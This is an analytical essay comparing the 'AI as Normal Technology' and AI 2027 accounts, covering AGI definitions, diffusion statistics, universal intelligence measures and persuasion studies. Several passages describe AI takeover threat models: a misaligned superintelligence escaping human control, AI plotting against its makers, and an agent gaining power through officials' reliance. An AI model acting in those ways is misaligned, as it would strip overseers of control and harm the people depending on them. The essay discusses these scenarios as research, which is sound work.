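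Total incommensurability is not a serious possibility for the two AI camps. Five of their members signed eleven shared points, which is plenty of common belief by Davidson's standard. Kuhn's later claim could still apply to a few terms. And as with Davidson's yawl, the facts may not always settle which label fits, "parameter" or "worldview".

### Worldviews as bundles

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a theory much like Kuhn's early one in September 2025, in the guide to their essay in AI as Normal Technology. They describe a worldview as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence, tools for finding things out, predictions and possibly values. The parts reinforce one another, so anyone who judges a single claim in isolation, using the other side's assumptions, will think its author clueless. They add that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people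 who hold them.

They conclude that mixing the two accounts risks inconsistency, and that if the normal-technology account is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong as a whole than slightly wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example that the fast-takeover team often asks them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 and treats the lack of an answer as a defect. They reply that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other worldview, because they think people's choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. Another example is recursive self-improvement, the AI Futures Project's key point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in the guide that they gave it little space because they don't think it would lead to superintelligence. In their view, better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI systems.

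The second example does not support the theory very well. Both sides mean the same process by "self-improvement", and each can state the other's view of it in a sentence. Their disagreement is structural, about whether that process can overcome the outside obstacles. In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the core of their thesis is a causal framework and that anyone who shares it holds the normal-technology view. Their dispute with Alexander over whether AI could far outdo people at forecasting and persuasion supports the theory better, because the two sides understand "human ability" differently.

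*Worldview* is still a fair name for their account, and some outside readers use it too. *On different worldviews*, a blog post that compares the two texts, attributes their differences more to worldview than to predictions. But calling an account a worldview does not show that its terms are hard to translate. Checking that requires writing out how each side uses a term, looking for wording both would accept, and seeing what that wording leaves out.

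### AGI, "normal" and control

In the fast-takeover account, AGI is a level of ability that a company can reach and recognise inside its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the term, and they say in their guide that people will not necessarily know whether anyone has built AGI, even afterwards, partly because the concept is imprecise. The two sides still share one meaning, since both accepted a joint definition of strong AGI as something like "humans in the cloud".

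That wording preserves the meaning of the term but not the way to tell when it applies. The camps already differ over how much benchmark scores prove. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on the normal-technology essay, raises doubts about benchmarks, and someone who shares those doubts will want to see a system do the job before agreeing that it can. The two camps could therefore share a definition and still disagree for years about whether a particular system met it. They would eventually agree, because a system that had run a law firm's casework for several years would probably convince both.

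"Normal" causes more confusion but is easier to translate. Narayanan and Kapoor say they mean that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that technologies divide into normal and abnormal ones. They admit that *AI as Technology* would have been a better title in an ideal world. Many readers took "normal" to mean "modest". Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, apparently in part because the model had disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since their thesis does not depend on models being weak.

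Other readers understood the thesis and still disliked the word "normal". Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for *Persuasion* in 2026, told him that something on the scale of electricity "still feels, in some senses, pretty abnormal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* likewise argues that "normal" is the wrong word if systems close to AGI will gradually replace people in much of what they do. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of that, because they regard unpredictable social effects as typical of powerful technologies, from cars to social media.

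Without the word "normal," the normal-technology thesis is that AI's effects reach society through the same slow institutions as those of earlier technologies, and that this gives people time to steer them. The AI Futures Project can deny this claim without misunderstanding it. The rewording leaves out only the original's advice that people should treat AI as a normal technology.

The words "control" and "alignment" are harder to translate. Narayanan and Kapoor use "control" to mean auditing, monitoring and the ordinary design of safe systems. For example, to prevent phishing, the use of fake emails to steal passwords, they would rather rely on email filters and browser warnings than on a model that refuses to write suspicious emails. Such a model would need access to a lot of personal information to judge its users' intentions, which would break the security rule that each part of a system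 gets only the access it needs. They use "alignment" to mean training that makes a model's outputs less harmful or biased.

The AI Futures Project uses both words as a spy agency might. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will stop everyone else, but nothing will stop Mossad. Intelligence agencies cannot rely on passwords, so they also worry that their own staff are secretly working for the enemy. The AI Futures Project thinks people will have to worry about superintelligent AI in the same way. In this sense, alignment means that the AI isn't plotting against its makers.

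Both sides could probably accept that control keeps people safe whatever goals a system has, while alignment gives it goals that make it safe. The AI Futures Project's main objection then becomes the plain claim that sufficiently capable systems will defeat control. But these definitions leave out the picture of AI behind each word. Asking which side an AI is on makes little sense if it is a tool, but it is the first question to ask if it is an agent with its own plans. "Tool", "agent", "control" and "alignment" depend on one another much as Kuhn's chemical terms did, and of the four cases this one comes closest to his later idea of incommensurability. Even so, both sides signed the statement that people should treat every current system as possibly misaligned, so each has learned to use the other's sense of "alignment".

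### How fast is AI spreading?

The fourth pair of words, deployment and diffusion, matters most to the argument, because here the camps disagree about the present as well as the future. The AI Futures Project writes that AI "appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever". But Narayanan told the *Hard Fork* podcast that technology adoption does not seem to be getting faster, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a blogger on technology and business. In the September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call the debate "surreal" and complain that new evidence makes each side more certain of its own reading.

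Supporters of the rapid-adoption view often share a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparison is unfair because Instagram isn't much use until a user's friends join, Spotify was at first invitation-only, and Netflix began as a paid service with few titles. They add that two months is too short for users to change how they work, and that ChatGPT apparently grew only from 100 million to 200 million users in the following year. Their own account leaves out later growth. OpenAI was reporting about 700 million weekly users by the summer of 2025, shortly before the guide appeared.

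Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite figure concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. The pair take this to show how little people use a capability that is readily available. But they also report that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically. Someone in the fast-takeover camp could fairly answer that the barrier was having to choose the model from a menu, and that OpenAI removed it with one product update. That is right about access to the models, but it leaves largely open whether anyone reorganised their work around them.

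The rest of the evidence has the same pattern. Each side's figures are mostly sound, but they count different things.

| Figure | Who uses it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year | AI Futures Project | People who use AI in their work at all |
| 62% of programmers in a survey use AI for coding | AI Futures Project | People who use AI for one kind of task |
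| 51% of government employees in a survey use AI at least several times a week | AI Futures Project | How often people use AI |
| Use of AI comes to about one hour per working week | Narayanan | How much of the work involves AI |
| Doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year | Narayanan and Kapoor | People who use AI for one serious task |

Both sides of the argument cite doctors' use of AI. The AI Futures Project's figure of 76% covers any use of ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors use AI, but that majority includes those who use it to transcribe dictated notes. The two figures measure different uses, so neither refutes the other.

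Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between deployment and diffusion explains most of this. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay places adoption between the two. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Both sides agree that deployment is now almost instant, since a company can update a chatbot overnight and reach hundreds of millions of people. Both can also agree that many individuals adopt AI quickly for small tasks, but diffusion through organisations is slower. In the summer when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, a little under one in ten firms told the US Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. The share has risen since.

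Separating deployment from diffusion removes the disagreement over whether AI is spreading at record speed, because the two sides were measuring different things. It also explains why the disagreement lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor at first attributed the widespread feeling of a tsunami to a cognitive bias, but they now say they were wrong. People used to get new technology slowly. A family might first use the internet at work, then buy a computer when prices fell, and by then know roughly what to do with it. With AI, people have to decide whether to take up a new use as soon as they hear of it, and they constantly hear that they will fall behind if they don't. Narayanan and Kapoor think that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels dramatically faster.

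Two disagreements remain that are not about words. The AI Futures Project denies that hours of use are the right measure. It points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. It also thinks that a few fast adopters, above all the AI companies, will determine what happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think most effects need broad and sustained use. Better surveys could show who uses AI and for how long, but not whether economic effects have to wait for the slow majority to adopt it.

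Software engineering is a better test of this than the surveys, because adoption there has gone furthest. Narayanan told Mounk that AI already writes most of the code and that the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He describes the job as a sandwich, with about a third spent deciding what to build, a third writing the code, and a third checking it, delivering it and taking responsibility for it. If AI did the middle third instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go one and a half times as fast. Narayanan says the outer layers have grown to fill the time saved. Mounk asked whether this only reflected the current stage of the technology, since agents might learn to test code against a company's needs, and new companies might form around AI from the start. That is a fair question, because the employment figures show that writing code was not the whole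 job but are much weaker evidence of how long people will be needed for the other two thirds.

### People in the middle

Several people seem to combine parts of the two accounts without confusion, which suggests that the parts can be separated. Mounk agrees with Narayanan about the speed of change but is unsure whether they agree about its final scale. Narayanan says that many of his critics are in the same position. The 2026 essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the labour market may change slowly up to 2035 but rejects the claim that people can control AI without a technical breakthrough. The journalist Derek Thompson also does not fully accept either account in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026).

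Narayanan and Kapoor write in their own guide that a reader can coherently accept their economic arguments and reject their safety arguments, or the reverse. They say the two are largely different once a reader accepts a few basic premises, chiefly that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on its definition. The economic case rests on the barriers to diffusion, and the safety case on control without alignment, which they think isn't especially hard. They say business readers took to the economic half in particular.

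This is hard to reconcile with their warning that they would probably be wrong as a whole. If the halves are separable, diffusion could be slow, as they say, while control failed inside a single company. By their own account, that middle position is coherent, at least as long as the system that escapes control is not a superintelligence.

Their warning does hold within each half, where one claim depends on another. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post about an analysis from the trading firm Citadel Securities, describes a popular combination of views, in which AI may improve itself very quickly but people and institutions adopt new things slowly, so there will be no explosion of growth and no sudden loss of jobs. Up to a point, this is Narayanan and Kapoor's own position, since they say their argument holds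 however fast AI methods improve. But the AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligence to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape, which would weaken the barriers that were supposed to slow adoption. Someone who combines rapid self-improvement with slow adoption has to explain why that would not happen. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that self-improvement would not produce a superintelligence at all. A person who accepts their conclusion about adoption but expects superintelligence by 2030 needs a different explanation.

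## Asking whether superintelligence is a definable endpoint

Anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 should be able to say what would count as its arrival, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can. They call the idea incoherent on some definitions and impossible on others. If the word has no clear meaning, no evidence could bear on the date, but the claim that superintelligence is impossible depends heavily on evidence about where the limits on performance lie.

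### Intelligence, power and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the common picture that places species along a line of rising intelligence, with people some way along it and future AI far beyond them. In passages of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that critics quote at length, they argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone rank them on one scale. They would rather ask about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People can do vastly more today than before technology because they have inherited tools and knowledge, and biology explains little of the increase. If AI is another tool, it also increases human ability, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI.

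*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is nearly true by construction. If the unit is a person plus AI, any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, argued that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where they think the human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But a person who always defers is not controlling the game. Measuring the person and AI together, as they prefer, hides whether the person could notice a bad move and overrule it, which is what matters most to their own safety argument.

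The distinction between intelligence and power holds up better. Narayanan and Kapoor develop it in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 follow-up to *AI as Normal Technology*, using a definition of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei's list includes proving unsolved theorems, ordering materials and directing experiments. Proving a theorem takes only capability, but ordering materials also takes permission, which people can withhold however capable the system becomes.

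AI 2027, the fast-takeover account, treats capability and power as distinct. In its story, Agent-5 gains power because officials find its advice so good that they come to rely on it. The two accounts disagree about whether enough capability leads people to hand over power they would have been wiser to keep, and a more careful definition of "intelligence" would not settle that question.

### How would anyone know?

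*AGI is not a milestone* compares AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because everyone could see whether it had worked, and because it changed the world at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI would have neither property. They argue that no threshold of capability brings sudden effects, since organisations still have to develop products, train people and reorganise. They also argue that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

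The essay appeared soon after OpenAI released o3, a model that some well-known commentators described as a kind of AGI and others as a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much better model with the same design that always finds the right web page and runs the right code. It would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine. It would satisfy some definitions of AGI but could not learn a new skill from experience without further training. They group the existing definitions by what each is based on and find a flaw in every group.

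| What the definition looks at | Example | Narayanan and Kapoor's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on the world | OpenAI's 2018 definition: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | It describes the state of the economy, so nobody can test a system for it in a laboratory |
| Internal workings | Understanding, reasoning and learning as people do | Nobody can observe these directly, and machines pass the substitute tests without having them |
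| Behaviour in tests | Scores on exam questions in mathematics and physics | Developers can raise the scores without making the system useful |

Medical research illustrates the problem with definitions based on effects. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Narayanan and Kapoor think people won't, and that AI therefore cannot do the whole job, however capable it is. Other definitions combine several kinds of criteria. METR's *AGI* quotes one from 1997 that requires a system to rival the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in almost any industrial or military operation.

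Companies have also had difficulty defining an endpoint. According to *Why there is no AGI*, in the newsletter natlikethat, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI used to let OpenAI's board declare that the company had achieved AGI and then withdraw Microsoft's rights to its technology. In April 2026 the companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. Both parties can recognise when a date has arrived, though they may have had other commercial reasons for the change.

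All this is good evidence that people will disagree about when AGI arrived, but weaker evidence that AGI would make little difference. Historians cannot agree on the year the Industrial Revolution began, yet it changed how nearly everyone lived. The claim that no threshold brings sudden effects rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion, which does not depend on whether people agree on a definition of AGI. They make an exception for recursive self-improvement, which might bring some sudden effects if it is possible, and they want early warning systems for it. But they object that definitions of AGI do not track it, since a company could have either one without the other. Helen Toner, the lead author of the CSET workshop report, started out more worried but reaches a similar conclusion. In 2026 she proposed that people who expect a sudden change should drop the term "AGI" and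 name the milestone they think will cause it, such as fully automated AI research.

### What would a better bureaucrat be?

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi raise another objection in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026). They think it is a category error to see large AI models as agents in the making, and compare them instead with markets and bureaucracies. All three work by coarse-graining, which means replacing a complicated reality with a summary simple enough to act on. Prices and census categories are summaries of this kind, and a language model is a summary of an enormous body of text.

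Every summary leaves something out, and the omissions affect who gains. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few standard grades so buyers could purchase it unseen. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a higher grade, and kept the difference in price. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to create new kinds of summaries, with their own omissions and disputes. On this view, it makes little sense to ask when AI will become more intelligent than a person, just as it would be odd to ask when the grain market did. They date the "Singularity", the moment of runaway change that science fiction writers put in the future, to the Industrial Revolution.

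Farrell and Shalizi question what "better" means when goals conflict, quoting the computer scientist Ben Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off." During the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to balance military needs against civilian ones, and no formula could determine the right balance because the two goals have no common unit. If Recht is right, "an AI much better than the best human administrator" may not describe anything definite, because people who weigh the goals differently would disagree about whether it was better.

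This is a serious problem for any definition that covers every cognitive task. It matters less for the fast-takeover story, which depends mostly on tasks with clearer measures of success. Engineers can check whether a training method reaches the same result with less computing power, or whether a program passes its tests. A machine could far exceed people at such work even if nobody could tell whether it would govern well.

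### Definitions that try to be precise

People who believe in superintelligence have been defining it for sixty years. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, which would lead to what Good called an intelligence explosion. He thought this machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. But his argument only requires a machine that is superhuman at designing machines, even if it is bad at poetry.

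In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is about as fast as a person but vastly cleverer.

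Speed is the easiest of these to define because measuring it doesn't require a scale of intelligence. Facing the Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us* points out that nerve fibres carry signals at no more than 75 metres per second, and that a machine can send them about four million times faster. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *How smart could a superintelligence get?* adds that machines could copy themselves and share experiences. These are sound reasons to expect machines to outpace people, but they do not show how much better the results would be, since a faster thinker still has to wait for an experiment to finish. *The Power of Intelligence* calls the assumption of ample room above humans implicit, even for a mind limited only by physics.

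The AI Futures Project answers the charge that superintelligence is an incoherent concept by citing a parody, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017), which adapts the usual arguments against superintelligence to prove that no machine can be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if size is measured by weight. But such puzzles matter only in odd cases, and a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

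The parody works because the jet is longer, heavier and more voluminous than a person, so it is bigger by every measure and nobody has to choose between them. The snake is longer than a person but narrower. Today's AI resembles the snake, because it beats experts at some tasks and fails at others that a toddler finds easy. "Smarter than humans" would still have a clear meaning for a system that was ahead on every dimension of intelligence, so the writer Kevin Kelly went too far when he concluded, on his blog The Technium, that the phrase is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions.

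It is harder to say how far ahead counts as "much better". The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released at the end of 2025, defines a superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In chess, for example, a typical grandmaster is rated about 2500 and the best player about 2850, a gap of 350 points, so the threshold would be 2850 + 700 = 3550. The strongest engines are rated around 3600, though on lists that compare engines only with each other.

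The same rule can be impossible to meet on a test with a maximum score. If the median professional gets 80% and the best gets 98%, the AI would need 134%. An AI can meet the definition only if tasks leave a lot of room above the best humans, unless "virtually all" exempts the tasks that don't, or the lead is measured another way, such as by speed. So even a careful definition rests on an assumption about how far performance can exceed that of the best humans.

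### A formula for intelligence, and its weak point

A measure covering every possible task would avoid arguments over which tasks to list. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists, found that most involve an individual succeeding at something in surroundings it does not fully know, and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then made this mathematical. An agent takes actions, receives observations and collects rewards, and its score is

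Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a maze, a card game or a simulated economy. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could generate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that needs three bits has a weight of 1/8, and one that needs seven has a weight of 1/128.

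Legg (2011) notes in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach this score in the limit, never calculate it exactly, which makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter justify the score's weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve preference, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

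A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A maze takes only a very short program in a language with a built-in command for mazes. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", a simple universal computer that they have to choose. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while agent B earns 0.2 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game. If the maze's program is three bits long and the card game's is seven, A scores about 0.114 overall and B about 0.032. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, the overall scores are swapped too, and B ranks as more intelligent.

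This choice of computer matters because the formula puts the length in an exponent, so a difference of twenty bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Mathematicians usually ignore the choice because any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so the lengths differ by at most a constant.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed how much an agent's score depends on the choice of reference machine. They proved that for any agent a computer can run, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the best possible. Such a machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves ordinarily while the agent does exactly what the foolish agent would do, and gives no reward forever after any departure. Cleverer agents depart and so score badly. Leike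 and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. They also showed that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, since there is always an environment that rewards the other agent's behavior more.

The result rules out a neutral ranking of all possible minds, so people and machines do not have fixed places on a single line. To that extent it supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But we can still compare agents on a list of tasks. If agent C earns 0.95 in both the maze and the card game, it beats A and B on either machine, and under any other weights. No list of human jobs would include the spiteful environments that undermine the universal measure. Strong AGI, as the five signatories of the joint statement defined it, and superintelligence, as the fast-takeover account defines it, both refer to tasks that people do. We don't need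 a universal measure to say that a system is better at virtually all of them.

### The argument about forecasting and persuasion

Once there is a list, the question is whether machines could far outperform people on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think they rarely will. They argue that machines dominate chess because people are slow, but that in many other areas people are already close to the irreducible error, which remains because events are partly random.

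Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, someone who always says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and nobody can do better. Someone who always says 60% will average 0.22, so an error of ten percentage points worsens the average score by only 0.01.

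Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly humans working in teams, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The AI Futures Project, in a reply that Alexander helped to write, accepts that some error is irreducible but questions why the limit should sit at the human level. It argues that people differ too much for there to be a single human level. The best talker in a village of a hundred loses to the best in a city of a million, and someone who knew only the village could never have imagined a talker like Ronald Reagan. It also cites the history of forecasting. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who began studying it around 1985, identified "superforecasters" who beat the previous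 best. Around 2015 the forecasting website Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Someone asked to name the limit of forecasting would have chosen professional pundits in 1980 and individual superforecasters in 2010. The AI Futures Project suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor are making the same mistake by treating the current record holders as the limit.

Its last argument is that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where survival didn't depend on getting the best possible Brier score, so it would be a strange coincidence if natural selection had stopped exactly at the physical limit for forecasting, a skill it wasn't selecting for. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that this could have happened anyway, because nobody knows where the limits to forecasting are, and it agrees that forecasting is one of the skills where humans are more likely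 to be near the limit.

A reader commented below the post that this misunderstands the claim. As the reader understands them, Narayanan and Kapoor denied runaway improvement, not the small and shrinking gains that athletes make. The aircraft carrier USS Nimitz is bigger than the Titanic, but not exponentially bigger, and Einstein was not exponentially cleverer than Newton. The reader mostly agrees with the AI Futures Project, but thought it should have argued that AI depends on something with a much higher limit, such as the number of transistors that fit in a building.

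I think the reader is right about the examples but gives the prediction slightly too much credit. Village talkers and superforecasters show that records can be beaten, which nobody disputed. The forecasting examples are also weak because better ways of combining predictions are tools that people use, and Narayanan and Kapoor count those toward human performance. But they also wrote that human performance is "essentially near that limit", and the evolutionary argument is relevant to that claim. Evolution gives no reason to expect the limit to be either close or far away, so the distance would have to be measured.

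Irreducible error is hard to measure because it depends on what a forecaster can know. An election that looks like a 70% chance to someone reading the polls might look like 95% to someone who could read everything. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that nobody with limited understanding can tell how random the world is. Its example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where accuracy had stalled at around 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier methods were mostly computer programs too, so the plateau reflected the limits of the methods people had tried more than the limits of human ability. Still, many researchers could easily have mistaken it for a natural limit.

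### Debaters, canvassers and a forecasting cup

The best evidence on persuasion so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and two other universities. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main one, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

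| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points above the control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament for online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the last row, 43 of them came back for eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

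The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

Most of this falls outside the wording of the prediction. The humans were trained, and a lead of four points over people who managed about ten is meaningful. But agreeing with a policy is not an action, and nobody's self-interest was clearly at stake. Donating is an action that costs money, but people who give to a children's charity usually think they are doing something worthwhile, so it is a poor stand-in for being talked into a scam. The researchers also didn't test teams of humans using simple tools during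 the conversation, which might matter because prepared text could make up much of the difference in speed.

The result counts against the reasoning behind the prediction more than its wording. If elite debaters had been near the limit of what a typed conversation can do, the AI could not have outperformed them by 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the cause was speed, the human limitation they had already named, since the AI only tied the debaters at human speed. But they had used speed to explain why chess was unusual, and it also matters in persuasion.

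The forecasting evidence is thinner. An AI system has won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open tournament on current events that runs for several months. Winning against a large field is impressive, but one season involves some luck, and the scoring rewards people who answer every question and update often, which a machine can do without getting tired. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be *meaningfully* better than trained teams with tools at forecasting geopolitical events. The Cup's entrants are mostly individuals, and its questions cover other subjects as well as elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor also attached no number to "meaningfully", so a test would need to run AI against organised teams of superforecasters over several seasons, with the margin that counts agreed beforehand. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes both predictions as already falsified or soon to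 be, but for forecasting this evidence supports at most "soon to be".

### Which part is about words

The conceptual disagreement is smaller than the word "incoherent" suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no single scale of intelligence runs from mice through people to machines, and Leike and Hutter's proof makes it unlikely that mathematics will supply one. More data will not settle whether to count a person using AI as the human or as the machine, or how much weight to give each goal when goals conflict, because these are choices about what to measure.

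Once both sides accept a list of tasks with agreed measures, however, most of the remaining dispute is an empirical one about how much room there is above the best humans on each task. That room varies by task. Chess had hundreds of rating points of room, typed persuasion had at least four points on a 100-point scale, and election forecasting may have very little. Separate estimates for each task would capture this variation, which a single parameter called "the human limit" would misrepresent.

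A low ceiling on AI's intelligence would not settle the disagreement. The AI Futures Project doubts that the definition of superintelligence matters much to it, because a machine no smarter than the best humans could still work many times faster, in as many copies as its owners could afford. Such a machine would be close to the "strong AGI" in the joint statement, which both sides agreed would not be a normal technology.

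## Matching the years and capability levels each claim covers

Two claims about AI conflict only if they cover the same years and the same level of AI. In the flooded town, Ada can say the main street will be full of shops and Tom can say it will be full of mud without disagreeing, if she means the fifth year and he means the first. Each camp tends to leave out either the years or the level. Narayanan and Kapoor tie their account to AI "far more advanced than it is today" and give few dates. The fast-takeover writers date events to the month, but in a story they thought would probably run slower.

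Eight central claims compare as follows once each is set beside the other side's view of the same years and the same AI.

| Claim | Who makes it | Years it covers | Level of AI it assumes | Does the other side deny it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world of 2027 will look much like that of 2025 | Normal-technology | 2027 | Whatever people outside the AI companies are using | No |
| Adoption of AI will be gradual | Normal-technology | The coming decades, no end date | Far beyond today's, short of strong AGI | Only as AI nears strong AGI |
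| Control can keep people safe without alignment | Normal-technology | The coming decades, no end date | Far beyond today's, short of strong AGI | Only for AI well above human level |
| People will outperform the best AI in many jobs | Normal-technology | Until at least 2075 | The best AI of each year | Yes |
| Outside obstacles will still limit AI that improves itself | Normal-technology | No dates | AI that improves itself | Yes |
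| AI will enter a loop of self-improvement | Fast-takeover | About 2027 to 2035 | AI that can automate AI research | They doubt it is near but do not rule it out |
| Automated coding will lead to superintelligence in a year or two | Fast-takeover | 2027 in the story, later in the authors' own forecasts | From automated coding to superintelligence | Yes |
| A misaligned superintelligence would escape human control | Fast-takeover | 2027 to 2030 in the story | Superintelligence | They deny that such AI is coming |

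The normal-technology claims about adoption and control mostly concern weaker AI than the last chapters of *AI 2027* describe, so they contradict it less than they seem to. In the joint statement, the fast-takeover authors accepted that adoption would be gradual before strong AGI. The AI Futures Project had already written that if AI stayed as limited as the normal-technology account supposes, control without alignment might work indefinitely. So the two sides disagree largely about how long AI that limited will remain the most advanced there is.

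Matching years and capability levels cannot reconcile the two accounts on jobs. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect their claim about jobs to hold for at least the next fifty years, so it covers any strong AGI built before about 2075. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think strong AGI, which does virtually everything people do, will more likely than not arrive within a decade. The two sides could still disagree about whether it had arrived, because Narayanan and Kapoor treat AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. But once both agreed that it had, the claim about jobs would be false.

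### What comes after the normal period

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what will follow the world they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They write that people will be better able to anticipate the next stage once the world they describe has arrived.

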